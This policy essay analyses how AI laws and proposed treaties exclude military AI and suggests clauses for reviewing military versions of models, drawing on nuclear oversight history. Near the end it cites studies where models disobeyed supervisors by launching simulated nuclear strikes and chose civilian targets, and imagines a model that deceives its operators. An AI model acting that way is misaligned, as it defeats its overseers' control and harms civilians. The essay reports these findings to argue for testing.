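The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the best-known exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the exclusion depends on the purpose the system serves, not on the kind of organisation using it. A private contractor's use of AI to gather intelligence for a state agency can therefore fall outside the Act.

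Recital 24, one of the numbered explanations printed before the articles, deals with systems that serve more than one purpose or change purpose. The text published by the Council of the European Union covers three situations:

- A company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes. The system is in scope, and the company must comply.
- Someone takes a military system and uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian or police work. The system comes into scope, and the new user must make sure that it complies.
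- An army uses a system that a company sold for civilian purposes. The army's use stays out of scope, whether or not it modified the system.

The company that sells one model to everyone therefore has the same obligations it would have if the army were not a customer, while the army has none for its own use. A separate version sold only to the army would be exempt. Claude Gov would probably not qualify for the exemption if Anthropic offered it in Europe under its US terms, because courts and legislators could use it too.

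The word "exclusively" strictly limits who else can benefit from an exempt system, but not what counts as a defence purpose. A European equivalent of ChatGPT Mil, supplied only to a defence ministry, might be exempt even when it fills in travel forms. Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly by the international law on lethal force, but that law does not govern administrative tasks like this one.

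The Commission's first proposal excluded only military purposes, and governments later widened the clause to include national security. When they did, ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, asked whether the clause would cover systems that companies built on their own initiative to sell to armies, and whether "military" included peacekeeping. The final text settles the first question because the exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity. It does not define a military purpose, so the status of peacekeeping is still uncertain.

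The addition also created a difficult boundary with police work, which the Act covers. The EU's Court of Justice has described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, including against terrorism, but police forces also fight terrorism. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, the difficulty of separating national from public security will probably limit the exclusion in practice, and the exclusion is hard to reconcile with earlier case law. In 2020, for example, the court held that EU law does not cease to apply to a state's measure merely because the measure is meant to protect national security.

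In a summary on its website, the European Commission says the Act exempts systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes, but Article 2(3) does not mention design. A drafter who copied the summary would make the exemption depend on the developer's original intention, which the developer can describe however it likes.

Some critics think the Act applies to military systems too late. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that regulators who first see a system when it enters the civilian market cannot fully examine how its makers collected data and trained it. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already face procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory". Those standards mean that somebody checks the systems, but not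 necessarily for the risks civilians would face. The problem is smaller for frontier developers as long as they sell their base models to civilians from the start. It would become serious if a developer trained a model for the armed forces and released it to the public a year later.

### Systems and models

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system adds the parts people need to use it. Developers of general-purpose models have their own duties, such as documenting how they built the model. If the training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes the model carries systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

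The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems" and does not mention models. The research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models", according to Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the current law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the military exclusion.

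Read literally, the difference means that the legislators named models where they wanted to exclude them, so a developer owes the model duties even for a model it supplies only to an army. But under Article 2(3), the Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security, and the reasons in recital 24 apply to military models as much as to military systems. The literal reading fits the text better, but a government that had paid for a secret model would contest it, and the question remains unsettled.

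The answer makes little difference to a mixed developer's base model, which is on the civilian market anyway. Space War reported in May 2026 that Mistral earns 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue from defence and has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. This defence work does not release Mistral from its duties for a model it also sells to companies.

A version adapted for the military is a harder case. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a business that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. Commission guidance from July 2025 suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.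 The invented developer's defence version took 2 units against 100 for the base model, so a contractor that had made it would fall far below that threshold and probably have no duties as a model provider. But the threshold is only indicative, and even a small modification could make the contractor a provider if it significantly changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. This exclusion could matter more to a safety reviewer than the military one. It suits a law about products, but a drafter who wants reviewers to examine the main training run should not copy it.

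The model rules also affect armed forces. In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, an Atlantic Council paper sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, Cheverton (2025) warned defence officials against relying on exemptions. Rules on general-purpose AI could change the products available to armies even where their own uses are exempt. Cheverton also pointed out that a register of the commercial models used in military tools could help an attacker who obtained it. That is a good reason to keep a register of model versions confidential.

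### "Related to": the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The convention treats national security and national defence differently.

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The party may still choose to apply it, as a state may opt in under the Joint Convention on nuclear waste. If it does not, it must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. Parties have no such choice on defence under Article 3(4): "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The wording closely follows the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which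 excludes defence from all its work.

Neither provision contains the word "exclusively", so a government could argue that training a shared base model relates to national defence because its army will use the result. The convention's explanatory report instead keeps dual-use systems in scope to the extent that they serve other purposes, but the report does not bind the parties.

Each state may also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or deal with the risks by other suitable means. The company with one model for everyone therefore has whatever duties its own government decides, and the duties attached to the same model could differ between two member states.

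*Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), a guest article from ECNL published by EDRi, warned that both the EU and the Council of Europe were considering such exclusions. It also warned that governments could revive prohibited systems in the name of national security.

### "Non-military": the UN scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with a "non-military" mandate. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. The panel does not carry out inspections and has no authority over companies, so a mixed developer has no obligations to it, however "non-military" is defined.

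The term "non-military" would cause more trouble in a review with access to models than in a review of published papers. It could describe the model, the customer, the use or the subject of the research. A panel that reads published papers would naturally take it to mean the subject of the research, so members could discuss a fault in a public model even if an army uses the same weights. A reviewer asking to see a developer's files would need the meaning settled in advance, because otherwise the developer's lawyers could choose it.

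### How common the exclusions are

No survey has reliably counted exclusions like the EU's. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills. They report that such exclusions "recur across the sample", but give no number because they deliberately left out defence and national security rules. Governments often don't publish those rules, so a researcher who finds none cannot tell whether any exist.

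The sample also omits the United States and China, where developers train most frontier models, so the survey does not prove that nearly every country exempts military AI. South Korea's framework act, which is in the sample, exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security and leaves the details to a presidential decree.

Other findings in the survey may matter more to a drafter. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires a model developer to have its model evaluated, so a military version often has little to be exempt from. The EU is also the only one whose binding law distinguishes models from systems. Where a law does not make that distinction, it is unclear whether an exclusion for military "AI" exempts the shared model or only the military's use of it.

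### When the text is silent

The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which set up the European Atomic Energy Community, does not exclude military activities. For years the Commission took this to mean that the treaty's health and safety provisions covered them. Britain disagreed, and in Hansard (2001) a minister restated its position that the treaty did not apply to military activities.

Their dispute reached the Court of Justice over Jason, a small training reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. Article 37 requires each state to send the Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the waste might contaminate another state. Britain dismantled Jason without sending the data. The Commission had a similar dispute with Britain over waste from refitting submarines at Devonport. According to Agence Europe's *Commission refers United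 Kingdom to Court of Justice*, the Commission's spokesman insisted that this part of the treaty covered military as well as civilian waste.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, the court's adviser, thought governments should hand over information about military reactors unless doing so would compromise essential national security interests. The court's Grand Chamber of 13 judges rejected that advice and ruled in April 2005 that the treaty does not apply to military installations, according to Agence Europe (2005).

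The treaty creating the European Economic Community, which the same six states signed on the same day, let governments depart from its rules to protect their defence interests. The Euratom Treaty had no such provision. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, the court concluded from this that military activities must lie outside the Euratom Treaty altogether. If the founders had meant to cover them, the court reasoned, they would presumably have given governments a way to protect their secrets.

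The second case concerned HMS Tireless, a British nuclear-powered submarine that spent about a year at Gibraltar from May 2000 while engineers repaired a crack in its reactor's cooling circuit. The Commission argued that Britain had not given people in Gibraltar the information a Euratom directive required about what to do in a radiation emergency. In March 2006 the court dismissed the claim because a directive made under the treaty could not cover anything the treaty did not.

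One lesson of Jason for drafters is that a clause protecting military secrets is evidence that the text covers the armed forces, even though it may look like a concession to them. Drafters who want military work reviewed should therefore include a confidentiality clause, and those who want it left out should exclude it expressly. By this reasoning, India had a stronger case for including military installations in the Convention on Nuclear Safety than its opponents acknowledged, because Article 27 already protected national security information.

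The two rulings interpret one European treaty, and a tribunal elsewhere might interpret silence about military use differently. They also concerned a reactor and a submarine that were plainly military, so they don't show how a court would treat an AI model shared between military and civilian users. A government that wanted to keep its developers out of review would surely cite them anyway.

European protection for the public remained possible despite the exclusion. The Jason judges suggested that the Commission could pursue the same health aims under a different treaty. It would have needed the support of the Council of Ministers, as Nuclear Engineering International noted, and the governments that had withheld the information would have had a vote there.

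### Whether to exclude military work at all

The choice of wording assumes that there should be an exclusion. Two proposals for international agreements on AI take opposite positions on that.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify states rather than companies. A state would qualify by regulating its civilian AI to an agreed standard. Certified states would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states specialised chips. The scheme leaves out military AI because governments would be unlikely to join an agreement that put their armed forces under international oversight.

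*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would have covered it.

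The limit depends on a training run's size, not its purpose. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries" and call for coordination that includes "all relevant companies and governments". An army could not lawfully exceed the limit, even if it kept the project secret or called it defence. It could presumably keep using its existing models, since the agreement would preserve access to current, safe applications.

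They argue that a partial halt would only hand the lead to someone else. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The same objection applies to a civilian halt with a military exemption, where the gap would close even faster because a government could move the engineers, chips and unfinished model from a company into a defence project.

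An exemption would also undermine their verification method, which is to find the world's AI chips, track new ones and monitor what people do with them. If defence data centres were exempt, inspectors would find it very hard to distinguish a permitted military cluster from a secret attempt at superintelligence.

Defenders of a civilian scheme can answer that an agreement covering military projects would not bind them if governments refused to sign it. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for a halt, and that verification could leak sensitive information. A civilian scheme can start sooner. It can also improve military AI without inspections of military projects, because companies train the base models that armies adapt. The nuclear negotiators made a similar choice in 1994, and most civil power reactors are now under review.

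Those on MIRI's side reply that this works only while armies depend on companies. If governments began to train their own frontier models in secret, the civilian scheme would not constrain the most dangerous projects, and the exemption would give governments a reason to start them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between a prohibition and a review. A single exempt project can defeat a prohibition on building something, so Scher and colleagues are right that a military exemption would defeat the purpose of a halt. An exempt model does less damage to a safety review, because reviewers still learn about every model they examine. Trager and colleagues therefore have the better argument about reviews, provided that the exclusion cannot remove a shared base model from review.

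### Proposals now being drafted

American legislators face the same choice in three proposals that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law, would each create a civilian regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

A bill can exclude military models through its definitions as well as through an explicit defence exemption. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Depending on how the bill defines release, a model delivered only to the Pentagon might not need approval, even without a defence exemption, just as the term "land-based" keeps submarines out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its definitions will determine whether those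 evaluators can examine a defence version built by another team at the same company.

Britain's Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. Its announced aims are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of them is expressly limited to civilian AI, so the agreement could still cover military AI, though many governments also favoured a broad scope when the nuclear talks began.

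### A clause for a safety review

A drafter who accepts the line recommended earlier, between model versions with the base model always in review, could combine the better parts of these texts:

> (1) The review covers every frontier base model, whoever commissions, buys or uses it. (2) The review also covers every version of such a model, except one that a developer supplies exclusively to armed forces or intelligence services for a purpose listed in the annex. The government concerned must notify the reviewing body of each exception. (3) An excepted version returns to the review if anyone uses it, even temporarily, for a purpose outside the annex. (4) Protecting classified information may limit how reviewers examine a model, but does not exempt the model from review.

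Paragraph 1 names the model, which avoids the uncertainty in the EU Act. In paragraph 2, "exclusively" keeps under review a version sold to both soldiers and courts, and the annex limits what counts as a military purpose. Paragraph 3, which comes from recital 24, is hard to enforce on a closed network, but it makes a false notification a breach. Paragraph 4 addresses the Jason ruling by showing that the parties considered secrets and still meant to cover shared models.

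| Wording | Who decides | What a mixed developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes | The provider or user at first, then regulators and the courts | Full duties for a shared model; none for a system sold only for excluded purposes, though duties for a military-only model are unsettled |
| Council of Europe: "related to" national security, or "relating to" national defence | Each state | Whatever its own government requires |
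| UN panel: "non-military" | The panel, within its mandate | Nothing |
| Euratom Treaty: no mention of defence | The Court of Justice | No ruling on a shared facility; the state owed nothing for a military one |
| Trager and colleagues: civilian AI only | Each state, subject to certification | National rules for its civilian models |
| Scher and colleagues: a limit on compute | The coalition's authorities | No run above 10^24 operations, and approval for runs above 10^22 |
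| The clause above | The government notifies; reviewers check that the purpose is on the list | Review of the base model and of every version not validly excepted |

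## Providing safety oversight for what is excluded

Under the clause above, a government could remove a defence version from international review by sending a notice. Anyone who relies on that version or might be harmed by its mistakes would then depend on the government's own checks. Nuclear-armed states have overseen their military plants this way since the 1940s, with results ranging from disastrous to excellent.

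### Three military accidents

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the complex in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The tank's cooling system had failed, so water in the waste evaporated and the remaining dry salts heated until they exploded with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city at Mayak did not appear on maps.

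Eleven days later, operators in north-west England found a fire in Windscale Pile 1, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. Neutrons knock atoms in a reactor's graphite out of place, which stores energy there, and the operators had to heat the core from time to time to release that energy. This time they thought the heating had died away too soon and applied more. Fuel overheated and caught fire, and the cooling air fed the flames.

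SL-1 was a small US Army reactor in Idaho, a prototype for powering and heating remote Arctic radar stations. On 3 January 1961 three servicemen were reassembling its control rods after a shutdown. The job required lifting the central rod by about 10 centimetres, but one of them lifted it by about 50. The power surged in a fraction of a second and the cooling water flashed to steam. The design was also at fault, because moving one rod should not be enough to send a reactor out of control.

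| Accident | Release | Deaths | Severity | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | About 740,000 terabecquerels, roughly a tenth of it beyond the site | No reliable count | 6 | The Soviet government admitted it in 1989 |
| Windscale, 1957 | About 740 terabecquerels of iodine-131 by early estimates, more by later ones | None at the time; estimates of later cancers reach about 240 | 5 | The fire was public within days, but the full inquiry report stayed secret until 1988 |
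| SL-1, 1961 | About 3 terabecquerels of iodine-131 | 3 | No official rating; often put at 4 | None |

A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The severity ratings come from the IAEA's seven-level scale, which dates from 1990, so experts assigned them long after the events.

Soviet officials moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, many of them months later, and told them little about why. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the account as rubbish. American intelligence had held reports of the accident for years without publishing them. In Britain, Harold Macmillan's government published a shortened account of the Windscale inquiry because he feared that the full report would damage prospects for nuclear cooperation with the United States.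 Engineers elsewhere had to wait thirty years to read the full report.

These cases do not show that military operators are more dangerous than civil ones. All three happened before modern civil regulation existed. Britain set up its civil inspectorate in response to Windscale, and until the mid-1970s one American agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The only two accidents rated at the top of the scale, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, happened at civil power stations.

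Both of those stations also suffered from weak oversight. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. At Chernobyl, the operators did not know about a dangerous flaw in their type of reactor, although Soviet designers had evidence of it from a 1975 accident near Leningrad. Oversight should therefore guard against secrecy and against a regulator's dependence on the people it regulates, both of which are more likely at a military site.

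### Outside advice at American weapons plants

For four decades the US Department of Energy and its predecessors judged the safety of their own weapons reactors. After Chernobyl, the energy secretary asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine the reactors. One of them, the N Reactor at Hanford, used graphite as a moderator, as Chernobyl's did, and had no full containment building.

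The resulting study, *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987), criticised the department as well as the reactors. It found that officials relied almost entirely on contractors to spot safety problems and propose solutions, partly because the contractors knew far more than the officials did. The department was formally responsible for safety but had too few experts to challenge what the contractors told it. The study recommended independent outside oversight.

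The department had already stopped the N Reactor in January 1987 to improve its safety, and never restarted it. That year it also cut the power of the Savannah River reactors, after the Academies' committee questioned whether their emergency cooling could cope with a serious leak. By the summer of 1988 it had shut those reactors down too, and only one ran again, briefly, in 1992. The country then had no steady source of new tritium until Watts Bar took over. It could manage by recycling tritium from retired warheads because the Cold War was ending and the arsenal was shrinking. A government at war might be less willing to accept a shutdown.

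In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the weapons plants. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. Its staff inspect plants and read classified documents, and the board sends formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject each one. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant, and it does not oversee naval reactors.

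The duty to answer in public gives the advice some force, since a secretary who rejects it will have to explain that decision if an accident follows. Secretaries still reject advice, as in 2019, when the department turned down a recommendation about protecting workers at the Savannah River tritium facilities, which handle the gas from Watts Bar. In 2018 the department had issued an order limiting the board's access to sites and staff, and Congress had to amend the law to confirm the board's rights.

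Vacancies have also weakened the board. In 2025 it fell below the three members it needs for a quorum. Without a quorum it cannot issue formal recommendations, although its staff can keep inspecting. A president who dislikes an advisory board can leave its seats empty, which has much the same effect as abolishing it.

### A strong internal regulator

No outside regulator has power over the US Navy's reactors, yet their safety record is excellent. Naval Reactors, an organisation shared by the Navy and the Department of Energy, controls them from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it up from the late 1940s. When he retired in 1982, a presidential order set out the organisation's powers, and Congress later made them law.

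The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, far longer than most senior officers stay in one post, and so does not depend on the next promotion. The organisation approves every reactor design, chooses and trains the officers who run the reactors, and sets the standards examiners use to test each crew. A crew that fails can lose permission to operate. Naval Reactors has also asked the civil NRC to review new designs, though it need not follow the NRC's advice.

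The US naval nuclear programme runs nearly a hundred reactors, about as many as all the country's civil power stations. It reports that its ships have travelled more than 170 million miles and completed more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

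The Soviet navy also oversaw its own reactors, with much worse results. Eight sailors died within weeks of a cooling failure aboard the submarine K-19 in 1961, and ten people died in 1985 when a reactor exploded during refuelling at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok. Keeping regulation inside the armed forces does not by itself make reactors safe. The American programme seems to have succeeded because its regulator has unusual authority, long tenure and deep technical knowledge. A defence ministry that cites Naval Reactors as a precedent should have to show that its AI regulator has these too.

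Even with those advantages, the method might not work for AI. Naval Reactors knows its reactors thoroughly because it controls their design, and it changes the design only every few decades. A defence ministry usually buys a model that a company trained, often without seeing the training data, and may replace it within months. The Pentagon's AI office has had at least four chiefs since 2022, while Naval Reactors changes its director every eight years.

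Reactor engineers can also measure temperatures, pressures and radiation and compare them with fixed limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws a similar contrast for treaties. Trained experts can independently check the physical measurements used in nuclear verification, but no method yet detects harmful behaviour in an AI model with comparable certainty. The paper concludes that current safety methods cannot guarantee the reliability of frontier models in military use. Someone overseeing military AI with Admiral Rickover's powers would still lack measurements like those available for reactors.

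The risk also falls on different people. A submarine's crew lives close to the reactor, so everyone aboard has a strong interest in its safety. When a model suggests the wrong target, the people at risk are usually far from its users.

### Britain's two regulators

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the civil regulator that licenses Britain's nuclear power stations, also licenses many of the country's military nuclear sites. These include the factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield that make and maintain nuclear warheads, the shipyard at Barrow that builds nuclear submarines, the Rolls-Royce works in Derby that makes their reactor cores, and the dockyard at Devonport that refits the submarines. Each operator must meet much the same licence conditions as a power company, and ONR can stop work that it considers unsafe.

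The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, covers what ONR does not. It oversees submarine reactors and the sites the armed forces run directly, including the Clyde base where Britain keeps its missile submarines. The two regulators have a formal agreement to cooperate, and they sometimes inspect together. At a warhead site, ONR can ask whether the building will withstand an earthquake and whether the operator has trained its staff, but it does not judge the warhead's design.

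The civil regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has enforced safety rules at Aldermaston without disclosing how a warhead works. In 2012 it ordered the site to deal with corroded steelwork in a building that handled enriched uranium. In 2018, after ONR prosecuted, a court fined the company that ran the site £1 million over an electrical accident.

The defence regulator is harder for outsiders to judge. It belongs to a safety authority separate from the branches that buy and operate equipment, but it answers to the same ministry. Its annual reports warned for years of a shortage of qualified nuclear staff, but the ministry stopped publishing them in 2017, citing national security. Shared regulation also takes more time, and a government-commissioned review of British nuclear regulation in 2025 criticised the overlap between regulators.

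Britain's arrangement suits a mixed AI developer best of the three. A civil body could examine the base model and the company's general safety practices, as ONR examines the building and staff training. A defence body with the right clearances could examine the military version, and each body could tell the other about any fault it found. The American safety board gives good advice, but a government may ignore it. Naval Reactors depends on an authority over design that no defence ministry has over a commercial model.

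### Who tests military versions now

No country yet has an AI equivalent of ONR with power over military versions of models. In the United States, the organisations that make, host and buy the models do most of the testing, and outsiders know little about what those tests contain. Some approvals give no assurance about how the models behave. The Impact Level 5 clearance held by the models on GenAI.mil, for example, is about protecting data.

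Three related government measures do not cover the advice a military chatbot gives. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing and review by senior officials, but a model that recommends targets to a human officer is not an autonomous weapon. The White House's 2025 rules on AI in federal agencies require testing before "high-impact" uses, but exclude national security systems. The NSA's classified benchmarks measure models' cyber capabilities, so they would not show whether a version of a model gives a commander bad advice.

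That leaves the Pentagon's own policy on responsible AI. In 2022 the department adopted a plan to implement it and assigned the work to a Responsible AI Division inside its Chief Digital and AI Office. The GAO examined the division's progress in a report published on 14 October 2026. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. In April, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because officials were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

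Three people cannot do much testing for a department that wants to give AI to three million people. Others may also be testing, since the armed services and individual programmes have their own staff. But the National Academies found the same weakness in 1987, when officials had a duty to oversee contractors but too few experts to do it.

The division is also part of the office that spreads AI through the department, so an official in the division who wanted to delay a model would have to persuade superiors whose job is to deploy it. That office has also lost standing. A 2021 memorandum made its chief the department's senior official for data and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, but in August 2025 the Pentagon put the office under Emil Michael, who later negotiated with Anthropic.

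After President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent noted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the office's redesigned website lists only the chief and the principal deputy. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who ran the Maven Smart System.

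The Pentagon has an independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors. The office concentrates on major weapons programmes, and a language model subscription probably does not count as one.

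The department sped up its adoption of AI while its testers were losing staff. Its *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 called for adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory rules on testing, contracting and hiring. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that many of the old barriers should be removed, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. In May, it let seven more AI companies onto its classified networks without adding matching evaluation staff or facilities.

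In June a presidential memorandum on AI in national security made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that models should be reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum did not identify an office to provide the assurance or direct any money to it. They also argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, its users will learn not to trust it and will work around it. This practical argument may persuade officers more than an ethical one.

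Tests for military tasks need to differ from ordinary ones. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of twelve models in which some disobeyed their supervisors by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), the testing company Vals reported in November 2026 that leading models chose civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school as targets in simulated combat. A simulation is a poor guide to how a military version would behave with its own tools, instructions and human supervisors. But a ministry that had never run such a test would not know whether its version had the same faults.

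Kornbluh notes that the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no power to license a military version of a model or to stop the Pentagon using one, so it may be a less natural partner for the Pentagon than ONR is for Britain's defence regulator.

Britain has published more of its rules. Since November 2024 a Ministry of Defence policy called *Dependable AI in Defence* has required each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI risk. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes what those officers have done on risk management, the assurance of complex systems and relations with industry. This oversight is internal to the ministry, and Britain has not extended its shared model of nuclear regulation to AI. France created a defence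 AI agency in 2024, but its main task is to develop systems. China publishes little about how its armed forces test AI systems.

### The case for weapons-style testing

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, compares AI with the weapons the Pentagon buys. A new weapon must meet procurement standards and pass safety reviews and independent tests before it reaches the field. The Pentagon also stations staff from its contract management agency inside weapons factories to watch the work. According to the proposal, AI "has no equivalent rules", even though the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial models into military and intelligence work.

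That is a slight overstatement, because the directive on autonomous weapons applies to some AI and the Pentagon tests models before approving them. But the claim is close to true for general-purpose models. The existing tests depend mostly on internal policy, which the Barrier Removal Board can waive, and on an office where most oversight posts are vacant.

The proposal would require a documented risk assessment and independent testing before the armed forces or intelligence services could use AI in a high-risk mission. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their tests, and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid a danger could face civil penalties. Legal protections designed for makers of traditional military equipment may now shield such companies.

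Disclosure by contractors would help, but a developer cannot report failures it cannot see on military networks. The developer and the military must therefore each have a duty to report incidents to the other.

The weapons comparison has limits too. The Pentagon can test a missile, freeze the design and buy the same missile for twenty years, but a model's behaviour can change whenever somebody alters its instructions or connects a new tool. One long test before delivery would therefore soon be out of date. Shorter tests after each change would suit a model better and might fit within the 30-day target.

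Congress is considering smaller steps. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defence secretary to set reporting requirements for large AI contractors and issue voluntary guidance, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress calls for further safeguards in the fiscal 2027 defence bill.

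### The minimum a state should promise

An international agreement cannot give every country a Rickover or an ONR. It can require a government that takes a version out of review to say who will check it instead. Four paragraphs could follow the clause proposed earlier:

> (5) A government that excepts a version must name a body to oversee its safety. The body must be independent of those who buy and use the version, and must have the legal power to suspend its use. (6) The body must test the version in the form its users will receive, before first use and after any significant change to its weights, instructions, filters, tools or monitoring. In an emergency a minister may permit use for up to 30 days before testing is complete. Users must keep records that allow the body to reconstruct an accident. (7) The government must promptly tell the developer about any fault that may come from the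 base model, and the developer must tell the reviewing body. (8) Each year the government must report to the reviewing body how many versions it excepted, tested and suspended, how many serious accidents occurred, and how many of the overseeing body's posts were filled.

Paragraph 5 would give the overseer more power than the American safety board has, because a board that can only advise depends on the goodwill of the department it criticises. The overseer could still sit inside the defence ministry, as Britain's defence regulator does, since few governments would accept anything else. The paragraph includes the words "in law" because officials can waive internal policy when they are short of time.

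The tests in paragraph 6 must use the delivered version of the model, since fine-tuning, tools and missing filters can all change how it behaves. The emergency exception is a concession to war, because a government would probably ignore a rule with no exceptions in its first crisis. A minister who uses the exception at least has to take responsibility by name.

Armed forces may object less to the records than to the tests, because they want the records for their own reasons. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should control its military AI instead of depending on a supplier. To maintain that control, they recommend logging the model version, prompts, human interventions and outcomes, and being able to return to an earlier version. An accident investigator would want almost all the same things, and the logs would stay with the military.

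Paragraph 7 protects the public most directly. If a military user discovers that a model deceives its operators under certain conditions, the version used by hospitals may have the same fault. The Soviet designers who knew about the flaw in Chernobyl's type of reactor did not tell its operators, and secrecy law could similarly keep an AI developer from learning of a fault unless the government has agreed in advance to release the warning. The warning can describe the fault without mentioning the mission in which it was found.

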